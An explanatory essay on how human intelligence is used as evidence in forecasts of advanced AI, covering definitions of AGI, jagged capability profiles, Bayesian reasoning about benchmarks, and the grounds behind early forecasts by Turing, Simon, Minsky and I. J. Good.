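# Human Intelligence as Evidence in Forecasts of Advanced AI

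## How human intelligence enters a forecast of advanced AI

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimates whether and when machines will match or surpass people at intellectual work, and what those machines will be like. Researchers have discussed the prospect since the field began. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both wrote about it in 1950. Governments, investors and AI companies now make plans that depend on it, and published estimates of when it will happen range from the next few years into the next century.

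Forecasters use human intelligence as a standard of comparison, because they usually ask when a machine will do what a person can do. They also use it as evidence, because they have had no other working example to reason from. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". The two uses are easy to confuse. For example, a person can learn a new trade in a few years, which is a good reason to test whether a machine can, but a much weaker reason to expect the machine to learn it the same way.

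### The basic terms

A narrow system is a machine built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are narrow systems that are superhuman at their respective tasks.

A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many different tasks. The familiar examples are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can be used to write, translate, program and do much else. Writers differ on whether such models count as general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) classes ChatGPT as narrow, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and claims that most experts do the same. Yet it defines narrow AI by a single function, which is an odd description of ChatGPT. A model can have many uses and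 still perform much worse than people in some of them, so it helps to have separate terms for range of use and level of ability.

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces that term to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition requires some self-understanding, autonomous self-control, and an ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built, but it does not mention people. So it was unclear from the start whether AGI was defined by comparison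 with humans.

Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains. (I. J. Good's term, in 1965, was "ultraintelligent machine".) *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar by requiring superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything. In its example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and the machine finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A forecast of superintelligence could come true under Bostrom's definition long before it does under this one.

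### Why human-level AI has no agreed threshold

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach human level has to decide which people it must match, on which tasks and with what tools, and how to combine the results into an overall judgment. Researchers differ on each of these choices.

Researchers compare AI with different groups of people. Genewein and colleagues use the median human, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and would report the percentage of that sample a system outperforms. Some forecasters use the best human professionals. Genewein and colleagues also point out that people with better schooling and technology can do more, so the same phrase describes a higher standard in 2050 than in 1950 unless somebody specifies the year.

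The choice of tasks matters just as much. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while Hendrycks and colleagues test ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and leave out physical skill and specialised professional know-how. Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI scale, which grades performance finely but classes breadth only as narrow or general, with a later scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that grades breadth. On the later scale, a system that operates across most human cognitive domains sits one level below a system that covers them all.

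Access to tools is a less obvious difficulty in comparing people with models. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a model's memory if the model may search the internet. They would at least give the human sample the same tools. But if neither side has tools, the result may not describe how people or machines actually work.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from problems of this kind that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and amounts to a sociological comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a definition based on people cannot be general. Both objections seem right about theory, and it is also doubtful whether intelligence forms a single scale. But these points matter less for forecasting, because a forecaster who wants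 to know when machines could do people's work needs a comparison with people, whether or not it is general, and can stipulate one. Problems arise when two forecasters use the same word but define it differently.

The wording of the target can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later. More evidence about machines does not always help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early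 frontier model. The parties largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

### Two systems with the same average

Averaging results across tasks can hide a weakness that matters to a forecaster. Suppose that system A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three tasks, system B scores 63, 63 and 64, and the median person scores 60 on each. Both systems average 63.3, so both are "human-level on average" by the same margin.

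Machine A is far better than the typical person at two of the tasks and nearly useless at the third, while machine B is slightly better than the typical person at all three. If the scores are percentage success rates, and a job requires all three tasks in succession with independent chances of failure, A finishes the job about 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B about 25%. An employer who needs only the first task would still pick A.

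In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes averages that penalise uneven scores. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, which gives low scores even more weight. As the penalty grows without limit, the average approaches the lowest score.

| Way of combining the scores | System A (90, 90, 10) | System B (63, 63, 64) |
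|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 63.3 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 63 |

The right choice among these depends on the job. The lowest score suits a job in which every part is indispensable, and the arithmetic mean suits one in which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. The stricter means are also very sensitive to scores near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, a total of 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. Fourati, who gives the total as 58%, reports a geometric mean of 16%, but only because he replaces the zero with a tiny positive value. A true zero would make the mean zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile beside the total.

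System A is superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, a profile the literature often calls "jagged". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) score a model on each task by how many human standard deviations it is above or below the human average, then measure jaggedness by the spread of those scores. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of an expert human group on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its mean score was therefore +0.49, which is "above human", with a spread of 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the mean rose to 1.38 and the spread fell to 0.91, mostly because the newer model had caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures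 only to show the method.

People have uneven abilities too. Morris and colleagues count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble those of people, so "uneven" in their sense means uneven in a different way from people.

### Five inferences from the human case

Forecasters have drawn at least five separate conclusions from the existence of human intelligence: that general intelligence is physically possible, what resources it needs, when machines will have it, how fast they will then pass the human level, and what form an advanced system will take. They often present an argument for one of these conclusions as if it supported all of them.

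Brains are physical objects and they produce general intelligence, so the laws of physics do not forbid it. (Someone who thinks the mind is more than the working of the brain would reject the premise that brains produce general intelligence.) This argument does not show that anyone will ever be able to afford the computation needed to match a brain.

Estimates of the resources needed for advanced AI also start from the brain, usually from a figure for how much computation it performs. Even if that figure is correct, forecasters need assumptions about chip prices, available funding and program efficiency to turn it into a date. Sarma and colleagues describe the best-known model of this type, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 with a median arrival date around 2050. Later analyses that updated the trends in such models moved the central estimates to around 2030.

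The date when human-level AI arrives does not determine how fast AI will improve afterward. Two people may both expect human-level AI in 2035, while one expects superintelligence within months and the other expects a plateau of decades. Tom Davidson's model of this transition, which Sarma and colleagues also describe, depends on how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. The human level is the starting point in that model and contributes little else. Even that starting point may not be sharply defined. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to already be superhuman at many tasks.

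A correct forecast of the possibility, resources, date and speed of advanced AI would not reveal its form. Genewein and colleagues describe a single superintelligence that might consist of millions of running copies, rather than the one mind in one body with one stream of experience that the human example suggests. Engineers could pause the copies, back them up and move them to other hardware, and the copies could share what they learn directly. Genewein and colleagues caution that intuitions based on human intelligence often fail for such systems. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which thinks by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as we do, and says that a machine could have either without the other. Burnell and colleagues make the same distinction in their tests, which record what a system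 accomplishes but not how it does so.

### What makes an observation evidence

An observation supports an assumption if the observation is more likely when the assumption is true than when it is false. The size of the gap matters, and probability theory gives the rule:

odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the assumption is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

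When the fraction equals 1, even a striking observation changes nothing. The existence of human brains is much more likely if physics permits general intelligence than if physics forbids it, so it is strong evidence that general intelligence is possible. But brains would exist whether human-level AI arrived in 2039 or in 2139, so their existence alone is no evidence about whether it will arrive before 2040.

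With test results, the fraction can shrink without anybody noticing. Suppose a model scores highly on a published exam, and we want to know whether it has the ability the exam measures in people. The probability of such a score might be 90% if the model has the ability and 60% if it doesn't, since it may have seen the answers during training. The fraction is then 90/60, or 1.5, and somebody who started at even odds should move only to 60% confidence that the model has the ability. If the questions were unpublished, the second probability might drop to 10%. The fraction would then be 9, and the same score would justify 90% confidence. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Burnell and colleagues want their tests kept private.

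Evidence from the human case also comes from different sources, and forecasters have often said "how people think" without saying which source they meant. A woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may notice herself multiplying 17 by 20, then 17 by 4, and adding the results. If she treats this as evidence of how thinking works, she is using introspection. A psychologist who times her, counts her mistakes and compares her with two hundred other people is observing behaviour. A neuroscientist who counts neurons or measures the energy her brain uses is collecting physical facts.

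What people say about their own thinking can be used as behavioural data as well as introspection. Psychologists sometimes ask people to talk while they solve a problem, and the verbatim record is called a think-aloud protocol. A person's words may be identical to her private introspective report, but the investigator uses them as data about how she solves the problem and checks them against her timings and errors. The investigator need not accept her theory of her own mind.

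Physical facts about brains help forecasters judge whether advanced AI is possible and what resources it would need. Human behaviour sets the standard that a machine has to reach, and modern definitions rely on it heavily. For example, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is based on a theory of abilities that comes from more than a century of statistical work on people's test scores. A forecaster could learn something from introspection about the form advanced AI will take, but only if what people notice about their thinking is accurate and a machine must work in the same way. Burnell and colleagues include the generation of internal thoughts in their list of abilities, but they concede that such thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. Only the publications of the first forecasters of thinking machines can show whether they relied on introspection anyway.

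## What the early forecasts gave as their grounds

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, predicted when people would accept that machines think, but admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, thought Turing had written it more as propaganda than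 as philosophy.

### Turing's estimate of the job

As evidence, Turing offered an estimate of how much work the machine would take. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and guessed that people use most of their storage for visual impressions and very little for the higher types of thinking. So he would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ digits, at least against a blind man. By his figure, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits. Speed did not worry him, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

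That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This assumes that nobody takes a day off and, as he said, that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket.

Turing assumed the fifty years and calculated that the job would need sixty workers, so the calculation doesn't produce the date. By the same arithmetic, six hundred programmers could do the job in five years, and six would need five hundred. He showed that the job was not absurdly large for the time he allowed, which is useful but much weaker than a reason to expect success around 2000. He did use himself as a source of data, but he measured his output rather than relying on introspection.

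The human mind had more influence on the design Turing proposed. Having sixty people program the machine over fifty years seemed slow, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. He also compared minds to atomic piles and onions, calling these comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief". None of these ideas depends on what thinking feels like from the inside. Turing argued against demanding that sort of evidence, because a person who accepts only first-hand experience of thinking would have to doubt that other people think.

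Turing also thought that sceptics had seen thousands of machines, each useless outside one narrow purpose, and had wrongly concluded that all machines must be like that. He blamed many of these limits on the machines' small storage capacity. A few years later, other forecasters began to treat existing machines as evidence for optimism.

### Extrapolating from the first programs

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in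 psychology would take the form of computer programs or, in the fuller wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon gave his reasons in the same talk, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them at length. He relied on programs that already worked and on the speed of research. Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer played a fair game of checkers, another designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples.

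Simon's argument also drew on human thinking. He said that researchers now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, a heuristic being a rule of thumb that often leads to a solution but does not guarantee one. He claimed that this theory explained how people solve problems and that programmers could use it to make a computer solve them. As evidence, he said that his group was using the theorem-proving program to predict how people behave when working on such problems.

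Simon's own definitions show a weakness in the extrapolation. He called a problem ill-structured if its essential variables are words rather than numbers, if its goal is vague, or if nobody has a practical procedure for computing the answer. Chess and theorem proving are ill-structured only because they lack a practical procedure. Their goals are exact, and a machine can check whether it has reached them. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, one of Simon's examples, has no such check. A program that finds proofs is therefore fairly good evidence that machines can solve other problems with exact goals, but much weaker evidence that they can draft sick-leave policies. Yet Simon went on to say, without giving a date, that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

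The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) mocked a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets, which was never to make a negative prediction. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in their own *Letter to the Editor*. They summarised his charges, that they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. The chess forecast was thirty years too early, as IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. A recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page traces that forecast to the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had written at the RAND Corporation. The person recalling it had laughed at the articles about the program because he knew too much about chess.

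Simon never withdrew the predictions. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an exchange of emails, he called them a highly successful exercise in futurology and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again for the same reasons. He added that these reasons had nothing to do with the Turing test. His account is some evidence that the grounds he stated in 1957 were his real ones, although people can misremember their reasons after forty years.

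Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, argued similarly. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Minsky's 1967 statement that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. As evidence, Minsky listed programs that played games, learned to play games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. At a panel discussion in 1961, he had also pointed to the rate of progress, saying that the IBM 704 computer was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years before. The machine was the same, so the improvement came from the programs. He thought it possible that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it.

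### Chess as the core of intelligence

Early researchers needed a further belief to treat a program's skill at chess as evidence about intelligence in general. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck described this belief in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes. They wrote that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s were convinced that great underlying principles characterise all intelligent behaviour, and that these could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else and then applied to other work. They believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour.

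The belief needs at least three assumptions. The first is that intelligent behaviour has a common core, rather than many separate abilities. The second is that good human chess players use this core, rather than skills specific to the game. The third is that a machine could not play great chess without this core. Feigenbaum and McCorduck attacked the first two by pointing to brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional and to brilliant people who play mediocre chess. But even if every chess master were a genius, the third could still be false, because a machine might win by a method that no person uses and that works for little else.

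In terms of the likelihood rule, the early researchers thought a machine without general intelligence was very unlikely to become a chess champion, so they expected a victory at chess to be strong evidence of general intelligence. If narrow methods can win, a win is nearly as likely without general intelligence as with it, and changes the odds very little.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), written before any machine had beaten a chess champion, the mathematician and cryptographer I. J. Good noted that a computer would sometimes defeat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. He made a modest case for chess programs, saying that they shed light on artificial intelligence and are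 not too hard to write. He also observed that much of imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, so a machine might look imaginative even to its programmer.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck traced the chess assumption to a theory about common principles, which people can hold without consulting their own experience. They did not report that the assumption came from introspection, such as a player's feeling that chess takes hard thinking.

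### The intelligence explosion

Good is best known for an argument about what happens after machines pass the human level. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than any person can.
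3. The machines it designs are better than it is, and they can design better ones still.
4. The process repeats in an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence is left far behind.
5. People then need never invent anything else, provided that the first machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The second step follows from the definition. The third is plausible for the first round, because if people built the original machine by doing their best, a better designer should be able to improve on it. Repeating the step requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly, an assumption Good did not defend. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds 20 units, however many redesigns follow. If every redesign adds 10 units, the gain has no limit. We cannot tell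 from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The argument also starts from a machine that already far surpasses people, so Good had to explain why anyone would build one. The engineer B. V. Bowden had argued on television that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because it is easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good replied that if somebody could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for the factor of two. In a 1962 essay, which Muehlhauser quotes, he had supported a similar claim with evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent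 intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with Newton's intelligence only a small percentage more than the baby machine.

In the explosion argument itself, the human mind serves only as the standard that the first machine has to beat. The argument would work equally well if the machine thought in a way completely unlike ours. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use.

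### Good's costs and dates

Good used the brain to estimate the size of the project. He thought a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a person's brain and body, which implies about ten billion neurons. (The modern count for the human brain alone is 86 billion.) He put the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. A speaker at a then-recent meeting had suggested 300,000 synapses per neuron. Good also reported that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. The whale's neuron count is a real objection to any forecast that relies on neuron counts alone.

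To judge whether the project was worth the money, Good started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of the estimate for Keynes. Better design might make up for the shortage, since a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might do as well as a carelessly designed one of 10¹³.

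These figures bear on whether the machine was feasible and what it would cost, but Good did not derive a date from them. In his conclusions, which he introduced as primarily his own opinions, he judged it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Good gave little more support for his other dates. In 1959, according to Muehlhauser, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were therefore 20, 16 and 24 years away when he made them. He came closest to giving a reason in Good (1962), where he expected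 work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years because computers, and especially programming techniques, were improving.

### The brain as a blueprint

Good relied heavily on evidence about people when he discussed the machine's design. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of the 1965 paper to a theory of memory adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a cell assembly is a large group of neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. An assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase. While it is active, it suppresses activity in most of the rest of the cortex, so one assembly dominates at a time.

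Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They help determine which assembly becomes active next, along with the current assembly and sensory input. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies. Learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. Good used the theory to explain, among other things, how some people recite hundreds of digits of pi, proposing that the traces left by the last six digits are enough to determine the seventh.

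He also estimated how much of the cortex a word occupies, by analogy with punched cards. In the analogy, a library describes each document by 20 index terms and punches a random set of holes in a card for each term. The card carries the most information when the 20 terms together fill half the positions. If each term fills a fraction *f* of the positions, then (1 − *f*)²⁰ = ½, so *f* is about 0.034, or roughly a thirtieth. Good chose 20 because twenty questions is a reasonably fair game, and he admitted that the result was not much better than a guess.

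Good mentions introspection twice in the paper. He first wrote that the time since a memory formed seems "introspectively" to be recorded with roughly logarithmic accuracy, meaning that the error in our estimate grows in proportion to that time. He called this a conjecture that experiments could test. Later he defined the meaning of a statement by the probabilities that it will set off various assemblies, and warned that nobody could obtain those probabilities by introspection.

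Good also used observations of this type without naming them. He wrote that a wrongly recalled name blocks the right one for several seconds, or longer if we panic, and that we remember what a passage meant long after we forget its wording. He described thoughts that repeat when we are sleepy and new abstractions that arrive like a flash of inspiration. These observations all concern memory and thought, and he offered none of them as a reason to expect the machine by a particular year. Even for memory, he also relied on other evidence, arguing that recall must search many memories at once because nerves conduct too slowly to search them one by one. He supported this with statistics on how often people use different words.

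Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, came closer to a general defence of introspection. He opened the lecture with an epigraph from the neurologist W. Russell Brain, who held that mental experiences are the events we know most directly. The epigraph offers no argument for this view, and the lecture's first sentence gives a more practical reason for studying the brain, which is that it may be an imperfect thinking machine but is the only one available.

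### How optimistic the field really was

Muehlhauser investigated whether past over-optimism should make people distrust current forecasts by reading several histories of AI and tracing many published predictions to their sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. He knew of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computer power to the point where machines would match an estimate of the brain's power.

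Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate some of the famous quotations. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage he predicted that people would keep jobs that involve handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This seems only partly right, because Simon's prediction about jobs rested on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively most productive. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at nursing, the person may still end up as the nurse, although the machine is better at both. So Simon could have meant his technological claim literally and still have expected people to work.

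Another quotation is much more doubtful. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also gave Turing's first name as Ronald, and imagined the Stanford robot Shakey exploring the moon for months, though it could barely negotiate straight corridors. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation is best left out of accounts of what early researchers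 believed, and the 1967 forecast is enough to show that Minsky was an optimist.

Other experts considered the same machines and brains and expected slower progress. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, listed several differences between brains and computers. A computer's wiring is precise and one wrong connection can stop it, whereas the brain's local connections look rather random and it survives many faults. Computers mostly did one thing at a time, while much of the brain is active at once. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of computer that might be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he added that researchers could simulate at most a few thousand neurons, and that they would not know how to connect ten billion circuit elements even if they had them.

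Good knew about the same gap but drew a different conclusion because he expected an artificial network to learn its own connections through reward and punishment. They disagreed about whether learning could replace a wiring diagram, which counting neurons could not settle.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was not persuaded either. In the 1961 discussion, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static, and Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have joined the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have come closer to Shannon and Pierce after 40. He thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique would have helped persuade him. He also points out that the vast majority of early AI publications contain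 no forecast. If optimists were more eager than others to publish dates, the surviving forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

The surviving forecasts come from surprisingly few circles. Of the 65 in one collection, Muehlhauser attributes 5 to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. He gives the remainder as 29, but this must be a slip for 19, since the other three groups total 46, which is the "about 70%" of 65 that he reports. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the collection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists, co-founded the institute, which also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews.

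Forecasts from people who read and persuade each other provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If *n* forecasts have errors that correlate with each other at *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average of 18 futurists' published dates would be about as reliable as that of 1.9 independent forecasts.

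### Reasons for the date and reasons for the design

Most of the early forecasters had one set of reasons for their date and a different set for the kind of machine they expected.

| Forecast | Date predicted | Grounds for the date | Grounds for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | About 2000 | The brain's storage, the speed of computer parts and his own programming output, with fifty years assumed | A child's mind and its education |
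| Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 for four achievements | Early programs and the speed of research | A theory of the heuristics people use |
| Good, 1959 | About 1972 to 1989 | A guess | The brain as the only thinking machine available |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | A guess, with some support from better computers and programming | Evolution: first a lizard's intelligence, then a baby's |
| Good, 1965 | Before 2001, more likely than not | The writer's opinion | Neuron counts, Hebb's theory and some introspection about memory |
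| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation | Early programs | None given with the forecast |
| Moravec (two forecasts) and Waltz, 1971 to 1992 | When computers match the brain's estimated power | Trends in computer power | None given with the forecasts |

None of these nine forecasts bases its date on introspection. Two base it on the success of early programs and three on hardware trends, with the brain's estimated power as the target. Turing based his on the brain's storage and his own rate of programming, and Good's three dates are essentially guesses. Analogies with human minds or brains are far more common as support for a design than for a date, and Turing, Simon and Good all used them that way. Only Good openly used introspection, to explain memory. These counts do not cover later writers such as Vernor Vinge, Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, who may have had different reasons.

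A forecaster who finds his own reasoning orderly and easy to follow may expect to program it soon, and may leave that reason out of what he publishes. We cannot rule this out from the published texts for any of these forecasters. The possibility deserves most attention in Simon's case, because both his programs and his confidence drew support from his theory of human heuristics, which he and Newell developed partly from think-aloud protocols.

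## What introspection can show about machines

Newell and Simon based their theory of human heuristics partly on what people said while solving problems, but they denied that this was introspection. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon argued that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a paper test is, and that it differs from theorising about one's own thoughts.

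### The student and the General Problem Solver

In their best-known demonstration, from 1961, Newell and Simon studied a student who talked aloud while working on an exercise in symbolic logic. He had to turn one expression into another using only twelve permitted rules. One rule let him swap the two sides of "A or B". Rule 6 let him exchange "if A then B" for "not-A or B", and rule 8 let him reduce "A and B" to either half.

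They compared him with a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), that could attempt the same exercise. GPS has three types of goal:

- **Transform one expression into another.** The program compares the two expressions. If it finds a difference, it creates the goal of reducing that difference.
- **Reduce a difference.** The program looks in a table for a rule that affects differences of this type, and creates the goal of applying it.
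- **Apply a rule.** The program checks whether the expression has the form that the rule requires. If it doesn't, the mismatch becomes a new difference to reduce.

Suppose the program has to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two main parts are in the wrong order, so it swaps them and gets "(if not-P then Q) and R". The left part now has an "if" where the target has an "or". Rule 6 removes that difference and gives "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q then produces the target. Harder exercises take longer because a rule that removes one difference can create others.

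Newell and Simon set a printed trace of GPS's steps beside a transcript of the student's words, a comparison that Dreyfus (1965) examined in detail in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. By Newell and Simon's account, the program explained everything the student did on the task, with five exceptions. In one, the student applied both forms of rule 8 at once, while GPS considered each separately. In another, he said he should have used rule 6 on the left-hand side only, and went back to correct his earlier step. Nothing in GPS corresponded to this. Newell and Simon proposed to give the program "a little continuous hindsight about its past actions". Dreyfus replied that the student could not have rechecked every past step, so he must have had some selective way of knowing which one to revise.

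Dreyfus compared a theory with these five exceptions to a law of falling bodies that holds for all but five objects. That standard is too strict, since a theory that predicts most of a person's steps would still be useful. His complaint that researchers adjusted such programs to fit the transcripts is more serious. An adjusted program will match much of the transcript whether or not people's thinking works the same way, so the match is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new student.

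### Whether thinking aloud is introspection

Newell and Simon's denial seems right about the student. He named the rules he wanted to use and where he wanted to use them, and left the theory to the investigators. Even his remark about rule 6 was about the exercise, not how his mind works.

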